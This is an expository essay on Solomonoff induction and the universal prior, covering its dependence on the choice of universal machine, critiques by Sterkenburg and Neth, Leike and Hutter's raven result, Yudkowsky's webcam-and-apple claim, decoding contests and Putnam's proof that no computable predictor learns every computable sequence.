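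If the only hypotheses are coins of different biases, the numbers of ones and zeros in a history preserve all its evidence. A coin that lands 1 with probability θ gives every history with s ones and f zeros the probability θ^s (1 − θ)^f, whatever their order. The ideal predictor's hypotheses also include programs that print particular histories. A summary that treats two histories of equal length alike therefore loses the evidence that distinguishes a program that prints one from a program that prints the other. Only a summary that determines the entire history preserves the evidence between every pair of the ideal predictor's hypotheses.

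Background knowledge is also part of the total evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter describe including it either by putting it at the front of the observation string or by giving it to the universal machine as extra input and measuring the length of each program given that input. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory. A predictor that had been running since birth would already have this knowledge in its history.

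### The choice of universal machine

The universal prior gets its weights from program lengths, which depend on the universal machine. Its claim to objectivity rests on the invariance theorem. A universal machine V can run any program written for another machine U if V first reads a translator, which makes it behave as U. If the translator is c bits long, then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c, for every string x

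where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. The constant c does not depend on x. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, with its own constant.

A translator of 500 bits is only about as long as 63 characters of ordinary text, but it can change the odds enormously. Suppose V writes nothing until it has read a particular 500-bit password, and then behaves exactly as U does. The only exception is a 30-bit code that makes V print "switch" without the password. V is still universal, because it can run every program for U once it has read the password.

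| Machine | Length of "alternate" | Length of "switch" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 bits | 30 bits | 2^20 to 1 for "alternate" |
| V | 510 bits | 30 bits | 2^480 to 1 for "switch" |

Changing the machine shifts the odds between "alternate" and "switch" by a factor of 2^500. With 500-bit translators in both directions, the theorem allows a factor of up to 2^1000, since one program may become longer while the other becomes shorter. The first 999 bits cannot alter these odds. Two ideal predictors, one for each machine, can therefore receive the same 999 alternating bits and assign almost all their probability to opposite values for the next one.

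When two hypotheses do make different predictions, data can undo the shift, but it may take many observations. If each observation yields one bit of evidence, 500 observations are enough. Gaining 500 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis would take about 17,000 tosses if the probability of a 1 is 0.6, and about 1.7 million if it is 0.51.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this dependence to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Preferring the hypothesis with the shorter program favours "green" only on some machines. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever (the analogue of "green") is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones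 (the analogue of "grue"), but the reverse holds on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations.

### A fixed constant and a growing history

Defenders of the universal prior reply that c stays fixed while the data grow. In the password machine example, V's prior is U's prior multiplied by 2^(−500), plus the extra weight on "switch". Once the history departs from "switch", the factor 2^(−500) cancels and the two machines give identical predictions. On any sequence, the predictor for V loses at most 500 bits more than the predictor for U. More generally, any two universal priors dominate each other, so their predictions almost surely merge when the source is computable.

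Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They add that a predictor can avoid short sequences by starting from a long record of earlier knowledge, which in the extreme case is all of science.

Sterkenburg replies that it depends on whether we fix the machines or the history first. If we fix two machines and let the history grow, their complexities per bit converge. A gap of 500 bits is 5 bits per observation in a history of 100 observations, but only 0.0005 in a history of a million. But if we fix the history first, we can choose two machines that disagree about it by as much as we like. In the password example, we can do this by lengthening the password and moving the switch past the last observation.

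This reply is decisive for evidential support because the evidence anyone has is a finite history. Neth likewise observes that long-run agreement gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after any finite number of green ones. He also argues that computable approximations can lose even the long-run agreement. Adding all of science to the history does not remove the difficulty, because two hypotheses that agree on everything up to today and differ tomorrow keep their prior odds, which depend on the choice of machine.

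Another defence is to exclude machines such as V, which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as pathological because someone has to build the favoured string into them. They propose to call a machine natural if a short program can interpret it on an agreed reference machine, but admit that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* instead averages each string's output frequency over many universal computers. Its theorem requires assumptions about the set of computers, so the average still depends on which machines one admits. Excluding the password machine is surely sensible, but it relies on a prior judgement about which patterns deserve short descriptions, and the universal prior was supposed to supply that judgement.

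### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg's doubts about Occam's razor rest on a representation theorem about what happens when the machine's random input comes from a source other than a fair coin.

Let μ be a computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and let μ_U(x) be the probability that the output of a universal machine U begins with x when μ supplies the input. The universal prior M is the special case in which μ is a fair coin. Sterkenburg proved in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) that if any other measure of this kind replaces μ, another universal machine produces exactly the same prior from the new source. The machines must satisfy a technical condition, which always holds if the source gives every finite string a positive probability. The full representation theorem combines this result with the equivalence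 between universal priors and Bayesian mixtures with computable weights.

If the random input comes from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9, a program of ten 1s has probability 0.35 and a program consisting of a single 0 has probability 0.1, so the longer program has more weight. By the theorem, this coin generates the same class of priors as the fair coin. The rule that weight halves with each extra bit therefore holds in one description of the prior but not in others.

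The proofs of convergence and bounded loss rest on dominance, which is the same under every description. If we swap the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one, their loss bounds also swap, the other bounds stay the same, and the predictor still converges on every computable source. Sterkenburg concludes that, under the theory, good prediction is due to universal dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

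Other writers claim much more for the universal prior. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook in which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter call it completely objective, and they derive the preference for short programs from indifference. Suppose that a program of at most ten bits governs the world, and that all 1,024 ten-bit strings are equally likely. A three-bit program can be followed by any seven bits without changing its output, so 128 of these strings begin with it and its probability is 1/8. In general, a program p of length |p| gets probability 2^(−|p|), which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. But the representation theorem weakens this derivation, because equal weights for programs of equal length are a feature of the fair-coin description of the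 prior.

They also argue, more convincingly, that any other reasonable prior gives loss bounds that are about the same or weaker. A program that computes an alternative set of weights can also use them to encode the hypotheses, giving shorter codes to those with more weight. The shortest description of a hypothesis is therefore longer than this code by at most the length of the program plus a constant, so weights based on complexity are never much worse than any simple alternative. This is a real advantage, but it is again a dominance result, this time among sets of weights, and the constant still depends on the machine.

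Rathmanner and Hutter also compare the universal prior with ordinary indifference, whose answers depend on how one describes the problem. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls, each black or white, from an urn of unknown composition. Indifference over the number of black balls gives exactly 500 black a probability of about 0.001. Indifference over the possible sequences of draws gives it about 0.025, and makes 1,000 black balls in a row practically impossible. The universal prior changes little under a new description, because a short program that converts one description into the other adds only a few bits to the length of each hypothesis's program.

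Their last comparison concerns general laws. Suppose there are a million ravens, and someone starts with a uniform prior over the proportion that are black. After they observe 1,000 ravens, all black, the probability that every raven is black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent. In an infinite population, it would always be zero. As the theorem on merging opinions implies, the ideal predictor can become confident of such a law because it gives the law a positive weight at the start. This is a clear improvement, but any prior with some positive weight on the law would achieve it, whether or not the law is simple. Sterkenburg's account therefore also applies to the arguments on the other side. It shows only that these theorems don't prove simplicity to be a good guide, and simplicity may still be one.

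### The subjectivist alternative

The view that rationality leaves the choice of prior open goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. For these subjectivists, a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely and that will fail in some circumstances. Sterkenburg compares this with the standard lesson in machine learning that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others) and will fail where that bias is wrong.

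On this view, choosing a universal machine is another way to choose a prior. The representation theorem supports this comparison because it matches each universal prior with a computable set of weights. A statement such as "the history makes 'alternate' a million times more probable than 'switch'" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the machine. Two people with different machines can still agree on the likelihood ratio between individual programs and state exactly how much their starting odds differed.

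The subjectivist has the stronger case for any particular finite history, because a 500-bit translator between universal machines can change which hypothesis the evidence favours. The universal prior is broader than most priors because it excludes no computable hypothesis, but it still assumes that the true hypothesis is computable.

### Computable worlds and computable predictors

On a literal reading, the hypotheses are possible worlds, and giving weight only to computable ones amounts to certainty that the world is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that precise laws govern every physical system we know of and that a program can follow such laws, with random input where quantum mechanics requires it. They also point out that adding incomputable hypotheses would change nothing, because their universal prior is zero. A critic could object to that zero prior. For example,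 no program can compute the sequence that records, for each program in a list, whether that program eventually halts. The hypothesis that the source prints this sequence therefore starts with zero weight, and no number of correct predictions can raise it.

Sterkenburg describes another reading, in which the hypotheses are methods of prediction. A computer can plausibly carry out any method that people can specify and follow mechanically, whatever nature is like. The bound on the ideal predictor's total log loss covers every such method, and it holds even on sequences that no computable process generates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar spirit. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

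For a coin with an incomputable bias, this guarantee also limits the total loss. Laplace's rule, which averages over all possible biases, gives a history of s ones and f zeros the probability

s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

A short program can compute this formula, even though most of the biases are incomputable. After n tosses, the total log loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of the best-fitting bias by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits for a million tosses. The ideal predictor's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result that if any computable predictor does well in an incomputable environment, so does M.

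This second reading is easier to defend because it assumes nothing about the source, but it changes what a posterior means. If the hypotheses are methods, a large weight on Laplace's rule reflects its starting weight and its good record of prediction, not a degree of belief that the world works in a certain way. Using the posterior to measure support for a claim about the world requires the first reading and its assumption. Another difficulty with the second reading is that the ideal predictor is not computable, so it is outside the class of methods it is compared with.

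### How a black raven can count against "all ravens are black"

Jean Nicod proposed that observing an F that is G always supports the claim that all Fs are Gs. By this criterion, a black raven supports "all ravens are black". Carl Hempel showed that, oddly, a green apple should support it too, because the claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". The standard Bayesian response is that the apple does support the claim, but only very slightly, because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter accepted this response and hoped that the ideal predictor would give each observation the right degree of support, though nobody had proved that it would.

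Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that the criterion fails for the ideal predictor. Their first example uses a prior with most of its weight on three sequences.

| Sequence of observations | Starting weight | Are all ravens black? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-black things that are not ravens, forever | 1/2 | Yes |
| Black ravens, forever | 1/4 | Yes |
| One black raven, then non-black ravens forever | just under 1/4 | No |

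The small remaining weight goes to an ordinary universal prior, which makes the whole mixture universal. The predictor starts at least 75 percent confident that all ravens are black. Observing a black raven first refutes the first sequence and leaves the other two almost equally probable, so confidence falls to about 50 percent. Before the observation, the probability of a black raven given "all ravens are black" was only about 1/3, because most of that hypothesis's weight was on a world without ravens. Given its negation, the probability was close to 1, so the likelihood ratio favours the negation by about 3 to 1.

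For the general case, Leike and Hutter sort the programs that fit the history so far into five groups and use a letter to represent each group's total weight.

| Program | Predicts the new observation | Predicts something else | Writes nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prints a non-black raven | C | A | E |
| Eventually prints a non-black raven | D | B | none |

Only the programs in C and D remain after the observation. Confidence that all ravens are black falls exactly when the hypothesis loses a larger share of its weight than its negation does, that is, when (A + E)/C is greater than B/D.

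On every universal machine, seeing a black raven can lower the predictor's confidence that all ravens are black. This happens at some point in any computable sequence that contains no non-black ravens and infinitely many observations other than black ravens, if a black raven replaces the actual observation at that point. By then the predictor has become almost certain that all ravens are black by learning the sequence's regular pattern. The black raven breaks that pattern, and a substantial share of the programs that allow for the break also print a non-black raven later.

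Confidence that all ravens are black can also fall when nothing surprising is observed. Leike and Hutter show that it falls infinitely often on every computable sequence without non-black ravens, even an endless run of black ones, although it tends to one. These falls happen because some programs stop producing output. Such a program never prints a non-black raven, so its weight counts in favour of the law until the next observation rules the program out. If one rescales the prior to make up for the probability lost to these programs, confidence falls only finitely often on any such sequence. For randomly generated observations, their method does not determine which way confidence moves.

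Leike and Hutter blame the criterion rather than the predictor, citing an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone draws a bird at random, and it is a black raven. That outcome is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it provides about 3.3 bits of evidence for that world, where not all ravens are black.

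Good's example refutes Nicod's criterion as a general rule, because the likelihoods depend on the contents of the two worlds and not on the prior. The endless small falls are much weaker evidence against the criterion, since they come from programs that stop, and rescaling the prior removes them on computable sequences. The result about surprising ravens survives rescaling and holds for every universal machine, so choosing a more natural machine would not restore the criterion.

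## How much could be inferred from very little data

The examples so far compared a few named hypotheses on histories that a reader can check by hand. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on artificial intelligence, made a far more ambitious claim for the same kind of reasoning. He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence looking through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. He added that it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank above it, but the superintelligence would already have it "under direct consideration". He thought the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

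The claim comes from the commentary on a short story in which stars change brightness once a second, and the changes spell out a grid of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. A new grid arrives every ten years. Scientists guess that the first grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second grid supports this guess and shows the objects moving, and the third shows how their motion changes. Yudkowsky says that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years to analyse each frame of the apple. His reasoner therefore has a great deal of time to analyse very little data.

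Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer, but he puts the limit very high. On average, one more bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability. If deterministic programs predicting a 1 hold a share p of the weight and those predicting a 0 hold the rest, observing a 1 eliminates the share 1 − p and observing a 0 eliminates p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/2. Yudkowsky also notes that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity uncorrelated with it across the possible worlds.

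### The argument from bit counts

An uncompressed colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 50 million bits, and the laws of physics may take far fewer to specify. In a debate about Yudkowsky's claim on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, one member guessed that a program for general relativity, or for quantum field theory (the modern theory of particles and their interactions), would take less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). A one-kilobyte program has a starting weight of about 2^(−8000), so it needs about 8,000 bits of evidence to make up for its length, and a single frame can hold about 6,000 times that amount.

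The length of the laws is therefore not an obstacle, but 50 million bits is only the most the frame can hold. A bit helps to decide between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, published a detailed criticism of the claim in 2023. He gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, whose picture contains hardly more information than one from a toy camera.

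The estimate of a kilobyte also leaves out most of the program. To predict pixels, a program needs the laws and a description of the planet, the apple and the camera. Another forum member argued that this description would be much longer than the laws, so the ideal predictor might give more weight to complicated laws that connect to the pixels more simply. Some of the description is short. Once a program has laid out the observable universe, picking out one cubic metre takes about 270 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes about 60. Specifying the chance events that shaped this particular apple takes more bits, and nobody has calculated how many. A defender of the bit-count argument suggested that a few megabytes might cover everything. But a compressed copy of the frame would also take a few megabytes, so on that estimate one frame would not clearly favour the physical program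 over one that just stores the compressed copy.

### What "under consideration" could mean

On the weakest reading, the claim requires only that the ideal predictor give general relativity some weight. The predictor gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, including programs that calculate the theory's predictions to any required accuracy, so the claim is true before the webcam is on. The same is true of any other computable theory, including false ones.

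A stronger reading is that general relativity has substantial weight after the three frames. Whether this is true depends on how its likelihood and prior compare with those of its rivals. titotal argues against a version of this reading in which three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple and one of some grass would make general relativity fairly probable.

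The claim could also mean that a bounded agent would think of the theory, however probable it then judged the theory to be. An agent can fail to think of a theory that the data strongly favour, or think of one when the data are neutral. This reading matters because a theory must be formulated before anyone can test it, and formulating it may be the harder part for a reasoner with limited time. titotal recognises this reading but too quickly dismisses it as uninteresting, on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations without deducing them.

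### What the fall itself can test

Suppose that a webcam takes 30 frames a second and that somebody releases the apple at the first frame. In the first three frames the apple is 0, 5.45 and 21.8 millimetres below its starting point. If y₀, y₁ and y₂ are these positions and τ is the time between frames, the acceleration is

a = (y₀ − 2y₁ + y₂) / τ²

which gives 9.81 metres per second squared. But some parabola (or straight line) passes exactly through any three positions at different times. Three frames therefore determine an acceleration without testing whether it is constant. The fourth frame provides the first test, because constant acceleration requires

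y₃ = 3y₂ − 3y₁ + y₀

which is about 49 millimetres here. If the camera's exposure is long enough to blur the apple, the blur also records its speed and makes a rough test possible earlier. Even the estimate of the acceleration is poor. If each pixel covers one millimetre, rounding the three positions to the nearest pixel can change it by up to 18 percent.

Relativity changes the predicted fall by a fraction of about gd/c², where g is the acceleration, d is the distance fallen and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre, the Newtonian and relativistic predictions differ by about 10^(−16) metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. A larger correction, of about seven parts in ten billion, affects only the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, which the predictor has to estimate from the video anyway.

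We can convert such differences into bits of evidence. If two theories' predictions differ by δ, and each measured position has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, each frame provides, on average, δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits in favour of the true theory. For the table, we assume an error of one millimetre and, generously, that every frame shows the apple at the end of a one-metre fall.

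| Theories compared | Difference in position | Frames needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gravity or gravity that follows an inverse-square law | 5 × 10^(−8) m | 5 × 10^8 |
| No attraction between two apples or Newtonian attraction | 3 × 10^(−12) m | 2 × 10^17 |
| Newton or Einstein | 10^(−16) m | 10^26 |

The second row is for apples of 100 grams half a metre apart. Recording the number of frames in the last row at 30 frames a second would take about ten million times the age of the universe. Three frames therefore leave the likelihood ratio between Newton and Einstein at almost exactly 1. Even the ideal predictor, given only the apple's motion, separates the two theories only by their prior weights.

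Forum members disagreed about which theory those weights favour. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write down and less work to compute. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that computing time is irrelevant to the universal prior, and that Einstein's equations are also very short for someone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces. The reply is right about computing time but less convincing about symbols, because a hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory has to produce predictions, so its length includes the code that solves the equations. However, a crude solver can be short if its running time doesn't matter, and nobody has compared the lengths of the two theories' programs on any particular machine.

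A program in which everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate fits the three frames of the fall as well as Newton's or Einstein's theory does, and it is simpler, so it gets more weight than either. If a program with Newton's law of universal attraction is 100 bits longer, it gets 2^(−100) times the weight of the simpler program.

### Rival explanations

titotal lists several other explanations that a webcam could not exclude. The camera might be on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the pull might depend on some unseen property like electric charge. Two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, since they fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other. For the apples in the table, the attraction would move each one by about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, even if nothing else acted on them. (titotal's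 own figure is about ten times smaller, because the calculation leaves out the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The force of a gentle breeze is several billion times stronger. To measure such an attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out moving air.

These objections refute the idea that three frames would make Newtonian gravity probable. titotal also argues that Occam's razor counts heavily against Newton's explanation, because it requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. This argument is weaker, because the universal prior penalises long descriptions, not large objects. Stating a mass to the nearest power of ten takes only a handful of bits, even when the exponent is 25. The predictor would still need a reason to include the body at all, and the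 apple's motion does not provide one.

The spaceship also supports Yudkowsky in a way that titotal does not mention. Einstein started towards general relativity from the equivalence principle, which holds that within a small region gravity has the same effects as acceleration. A video of objects falling together could prompt an agent to think of this principle. The video would not be evidence for Einstein over Newton, since objects fall together in Newton's theory too.

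### Light, shadow and the structure of matter

The frames contain much more than the apple's position. titotal agrees that two images of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to infer three-dimensional space. Between the two images, markings near the centre move further than those near the edge, some disappear at one side, and new ones appear at the other. Forum members pointed out that shading might reveal the apple's shape from a single image.

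Shadows also contain information about things outside the frame. The Sun is about half a degree across in the sky, so a leaf one metre above the ground casts a shadow with a blurred edge about nine millimetres wide, which would cover nine pixels here. The predictor could infer the apparent size of the light source from the blur. If the shadows of separate objects are also parallel, the source must be far away and therefore large. This is stronger evidence for a universe with huge distant bodies than the apple's motion is.

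Readers who commented on *That Alien Message* suggested further clues, such as the blue of the sky, which depends on how small particles scatter light, and the shape of a water droplet, which depends on the forces at its surface. One reader outlined how such clues could lead to electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and finally a theory of gravity, but thought that the chemical composition of objects and the values of the physical constants would be hardest to find.

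The camera discards much of this information before the predictor receives it. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, each a weighted total of the light over a range of wavelengths. If we describe the light by its intensity at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10, the pixel gives three equations for 31 unknowns, so infinitely many spectra fit. A droplet or an imperfect lens that bends different colours by different amounts would spread some of the missing information across neighbouring pixels, but blur and noise would hide much of it.

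Another argument starts from the apple's existence. Real apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit as a search through all universes with simple physics for those in which the observed data would occur. With unlimited computing power, the ideal predictor could run this search and look for worlds that contain apples, grass and somebody filming them. If the laws it found included special relativity (Einstein's earlier theory of space, time and light), general relativity would be a natural way to add gravity. Both sides of the forum discussion accepted that general relativity becomes much more plausible to someone who already has special relativity.

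titotal answers with a trick. The two pictures in the article, of an apple and a field of grass, came from computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Images that look like apples can therefore exist without the physics of apples, and titotal adds that anyone running a small simulation would choose the cheapest laws that worked. But the universal prior ignores the cost of running a program. A graphics program also needs detailed instructions for the shapes and textures, so it may be longer than a program that starts from simple laws and runs for billions of simulated years.

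General relativity might have substantial weight for the ideal predictor, but this has not been proven, and it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Almost all the evidence would come from the light and the materials in the first frame, and very little from the fall that made the example famous.

### Thinking of the theory

An agent with limited computing power cannot simulate every simple universe. There are about 10^2408 strings of 8,000 bits, too many for it to examine one by one, and a later section gives reasons to think that no efficient shortcut exists for some kinds of program. The agent therefore needs something to guide it to the right hypothesis.

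Mathematics can provide some of this guidance. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them, and argues that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional space would still have invented projections. An agent that had already explored many kinds of geometry and symmetry would have far fewer theories to try. This argument, which hardly depends on the apple, is the best one for Yudkowsky's claim about bounded agents.

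The history of physics only partly supports this claim. Einstein formulated general relativity, and expressed confidence in it, before astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the Sun. The predicted bend was 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. But he started from earlier theories of light and motion that rested on a century of experiments designed to isolate one influence at a time. A reader of *That Alien Message* made a related point that to learn what dropping does, an observer needs to compare a dropped rock with one that nobody dropped. Similarly, the lamp and fan example required somebody to set the lamp by hand. A webcam cannot arrange such comparisons because it only records what happens in front of it.

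### Decoding contests

LessWrong members also informally tested how well people can find a short program from its output. In June 2022, a member called DaemonicSigil posted a binary file with a story about a possible alien message. Readers had two weeks to explain how a program had generated the file, and they did it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format. Readers first recognised the format, then noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that others came in pairs of opposite sign. One reader used these clues to work out the full rule. The sequence starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step, the program reads the next two unused numbers, x and y. If either is greater than 2 or less than −2, it adds x/2 to the end of the sequence and uses up only x. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x and uses up both. The first two steps add 0.65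 and 1.05, and the third adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The reader's program of about 20 lines reproduced all 134,080 bits of the file exactly. Very few strings can be compressed this much, so a coincidence is practically impossible. Finding the rule in this contest took ingenuity, but running the program once was enough to confirm it. The difficulty is reversed for general relativity and the apple, because the theory fits on a page but no analysis of three positions will confirm it.

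A harder contest, *Challenge*, followed. Its author thought the earlier file had been too easy because its format was familiar and each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. The new file came from a program of similar length that used only basic operations on whole numbers, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The author did not expect anyone to solve it, and wanted partly to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. Nobody had posted a solution in the comments by May 2024, and no later report of one has surfaced.

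For the ideal predictor, the two files would be about equally easy, because programs of similar length start with similar weights and running time doesn't matter. For people, running time matters a great deal. *Challenge* suggested that a faster programming language might cut the ten minutes by a factor of 100, to about six seconds. At that speed, a million guesses would still take about 70 days if each had to run to the end. Slow running is probably not the only difficulty, since a long calculation can also remove the simple relations between neighbouring numbers that led readers to the first rule.

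In a larger project with a similar aim, a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message on 24 May 2023 that a team had designed to resemble one from aliens. Three observatories on Earth received it, and more than 4,000 people tried to decode it, according to IFLScience's *Alien Signal From Mars Finally Decoded One Year On*. DePaulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a father and daughter succeeded on 7 June 2024. They used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule, and obtained diagrams of five amino acids.

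These successes show that people can sometimes recover an exact rule from little data without experiments. They are weak evidence about inferring physics from a video. The volunteers knew somebody had designed a solution, which ruled out most of the possibilities a scientist faces, and they shared the designers' mathematics, software and habits. In another forum contest, a member disguised a photograph of a bismuth crystal as the output of an alien sensor. One solver saw a picture even after dividing the bits into groups of the wrong size, and then identified it as a stock photograph.

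The unsolved file is hard to interpret too. One commenter thought many people had used up their effort and interest on the earlier contest, so the file may have gone unsolved partly because few people tried.

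## Why no computable agent can carry out the ideal inference

No program computes the ideal predictor's probabilities, however long it runs, so a faster computer would not let an agent match that predictor. It would help with the unsolved file, whose program finishes in ten minutes. The reason no program can compute the probabilities goes back to an argument against Carnap's inductive logic that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam required a general method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

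### Putnam's construction

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows.

1. Run the predictor on the history so far (at the start, the empty string) to get its probability that the next bit is 1.
2. If this probability is at least 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Add the new bit to the history and go back to step 1.

These steps form a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, but learning the sequence would require this probability to approach 1. The predictor therefore incurs at least one bit of log loss per observation, while the hypothesis that runs these steps incurs none. After n observations, the predictor has given the history a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

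The construction still works for predictors whose probabilities can only be calculated approximately. If the estimates in step 1 are accurate to within 0.01, the predictor never assigns the actual bit a probability above 0.51.

Laplace's rule predicts by counting. If s of the first n bits were ones, it assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| History | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
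|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The result is 01010…, the "alternate" sequence from earlier examples. Laplace's rule gives the first five bits a probability of 1/60, a loss of about 5.9 bits, which is worse than the fair coin's 5. Its predictions then approach 1/2, even though the pattern is easy to continue.

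A predictor that keeps separate counts for the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1 would soon learn to alternate. For this predictor, the construction produces 001 and then 0011 repeated forever. Any such repair leaves a computable predictor, which has its own failing sequence. The construction can also start after any history, so even after a predictor has forecast a million bits perfectly, there is a computable continuation on which it does no better than guessing.

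### Worlds that contain the predictor

The program that generates the sequence on which the predictor fails consists of the predictor's program and a few extra instructions. A world that can contain the predictor can therefore also contain a copy of it, connected to a device that always outputs the bit to which the copy assigns the lower probability. The copy needs only the same observations as the original. An opponent with the predictor's code could use this strategy in a guessing game.

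Random guessing does not help much. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) point out in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that the opponent can estimate the probability of each guess and choose the bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor in effect does no better than a coin toss.

A similar argument applies to agents that act. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a version of the universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, suppose that AIXI is computable and put it in a world that contains a copy of it. The world gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy would do, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect nothing from its usual behaviour, and would eventually expect more reward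 from deviating. But AIXI cannot act differently from an exact copy of itself, so it cannot be computable.

How much this matters in practice depends on the predictor. Laplace's rule is defeated by a very simple sequence that could turn up anywhere. The sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor may have no program much shorter than the predictor itself, so it might never come up unless someone had a copy of the predictor and a reason to construct the sequence from it.

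### Approximating the universal prior from below

The ideal predictor M learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem it cannot be computable. If M were computable, the construction in Putnam's theorem would produce a computable sequence, and some program, say of 500 bits, would print it. M would then give every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−500). But the construction would keep the probability of the first 501 bits at or below 2^(−501), which is a contradiction.

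Solomonoff and Levin avoided part of this difficulty by admitting hypotheses that may stop producing output. To see why this helps, suppose that a program could list all the computable probability measures. One could then compute a mixture of them that learned every computable sequence, which Putnam's theorem rules out, so no such list is possible. Sterkenburg compares this with a standard fact about functions on whole numbers. Given a computable list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of functions that always return an answer, the function

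g(n) = f_n(n) + 1

is also computable and always returns an answer, but it differs from every function on the list. If the list may include programs that run forever, the argument fails. When program n never answers on input n, g(n) has no value either, so g can be on the list. And it is easy to list all programs if nobody has to check which ones return an answer.

In the same way, one can list all the machines that might stop writing, and the mixture of their semimeasures belongs to the same class as its components. This closure requires allowing machines that might stop writing, which is why some probability is missing from M.

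An algorithm can also approximate M(x). It runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round and starting new ones as it goes. Whenever a minimal program p finishes writing x, the algorithm adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

The total at any stage is a lower bound on M(x), but an agent cannot tell how far below M(x) it is. If another program could approximate M(x) from above, the agent could run both programs until their values nearly met. That would make M computable, which it is not, so no such program exists.

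### Why the predictions are harder to approximate

A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x) or M(x0)/M(x), of two numbers that are both still rising. An increase in the numerator raises the estimate, and an increase in the denominator lowers it. For example, suppose the agent uses the toy machine from the first section, the history is 01, and the agent is estimating the probability that the next bit is 0.

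| Latest discovery | Total for 01 | Total for 010 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 10 writes 010 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.00 |
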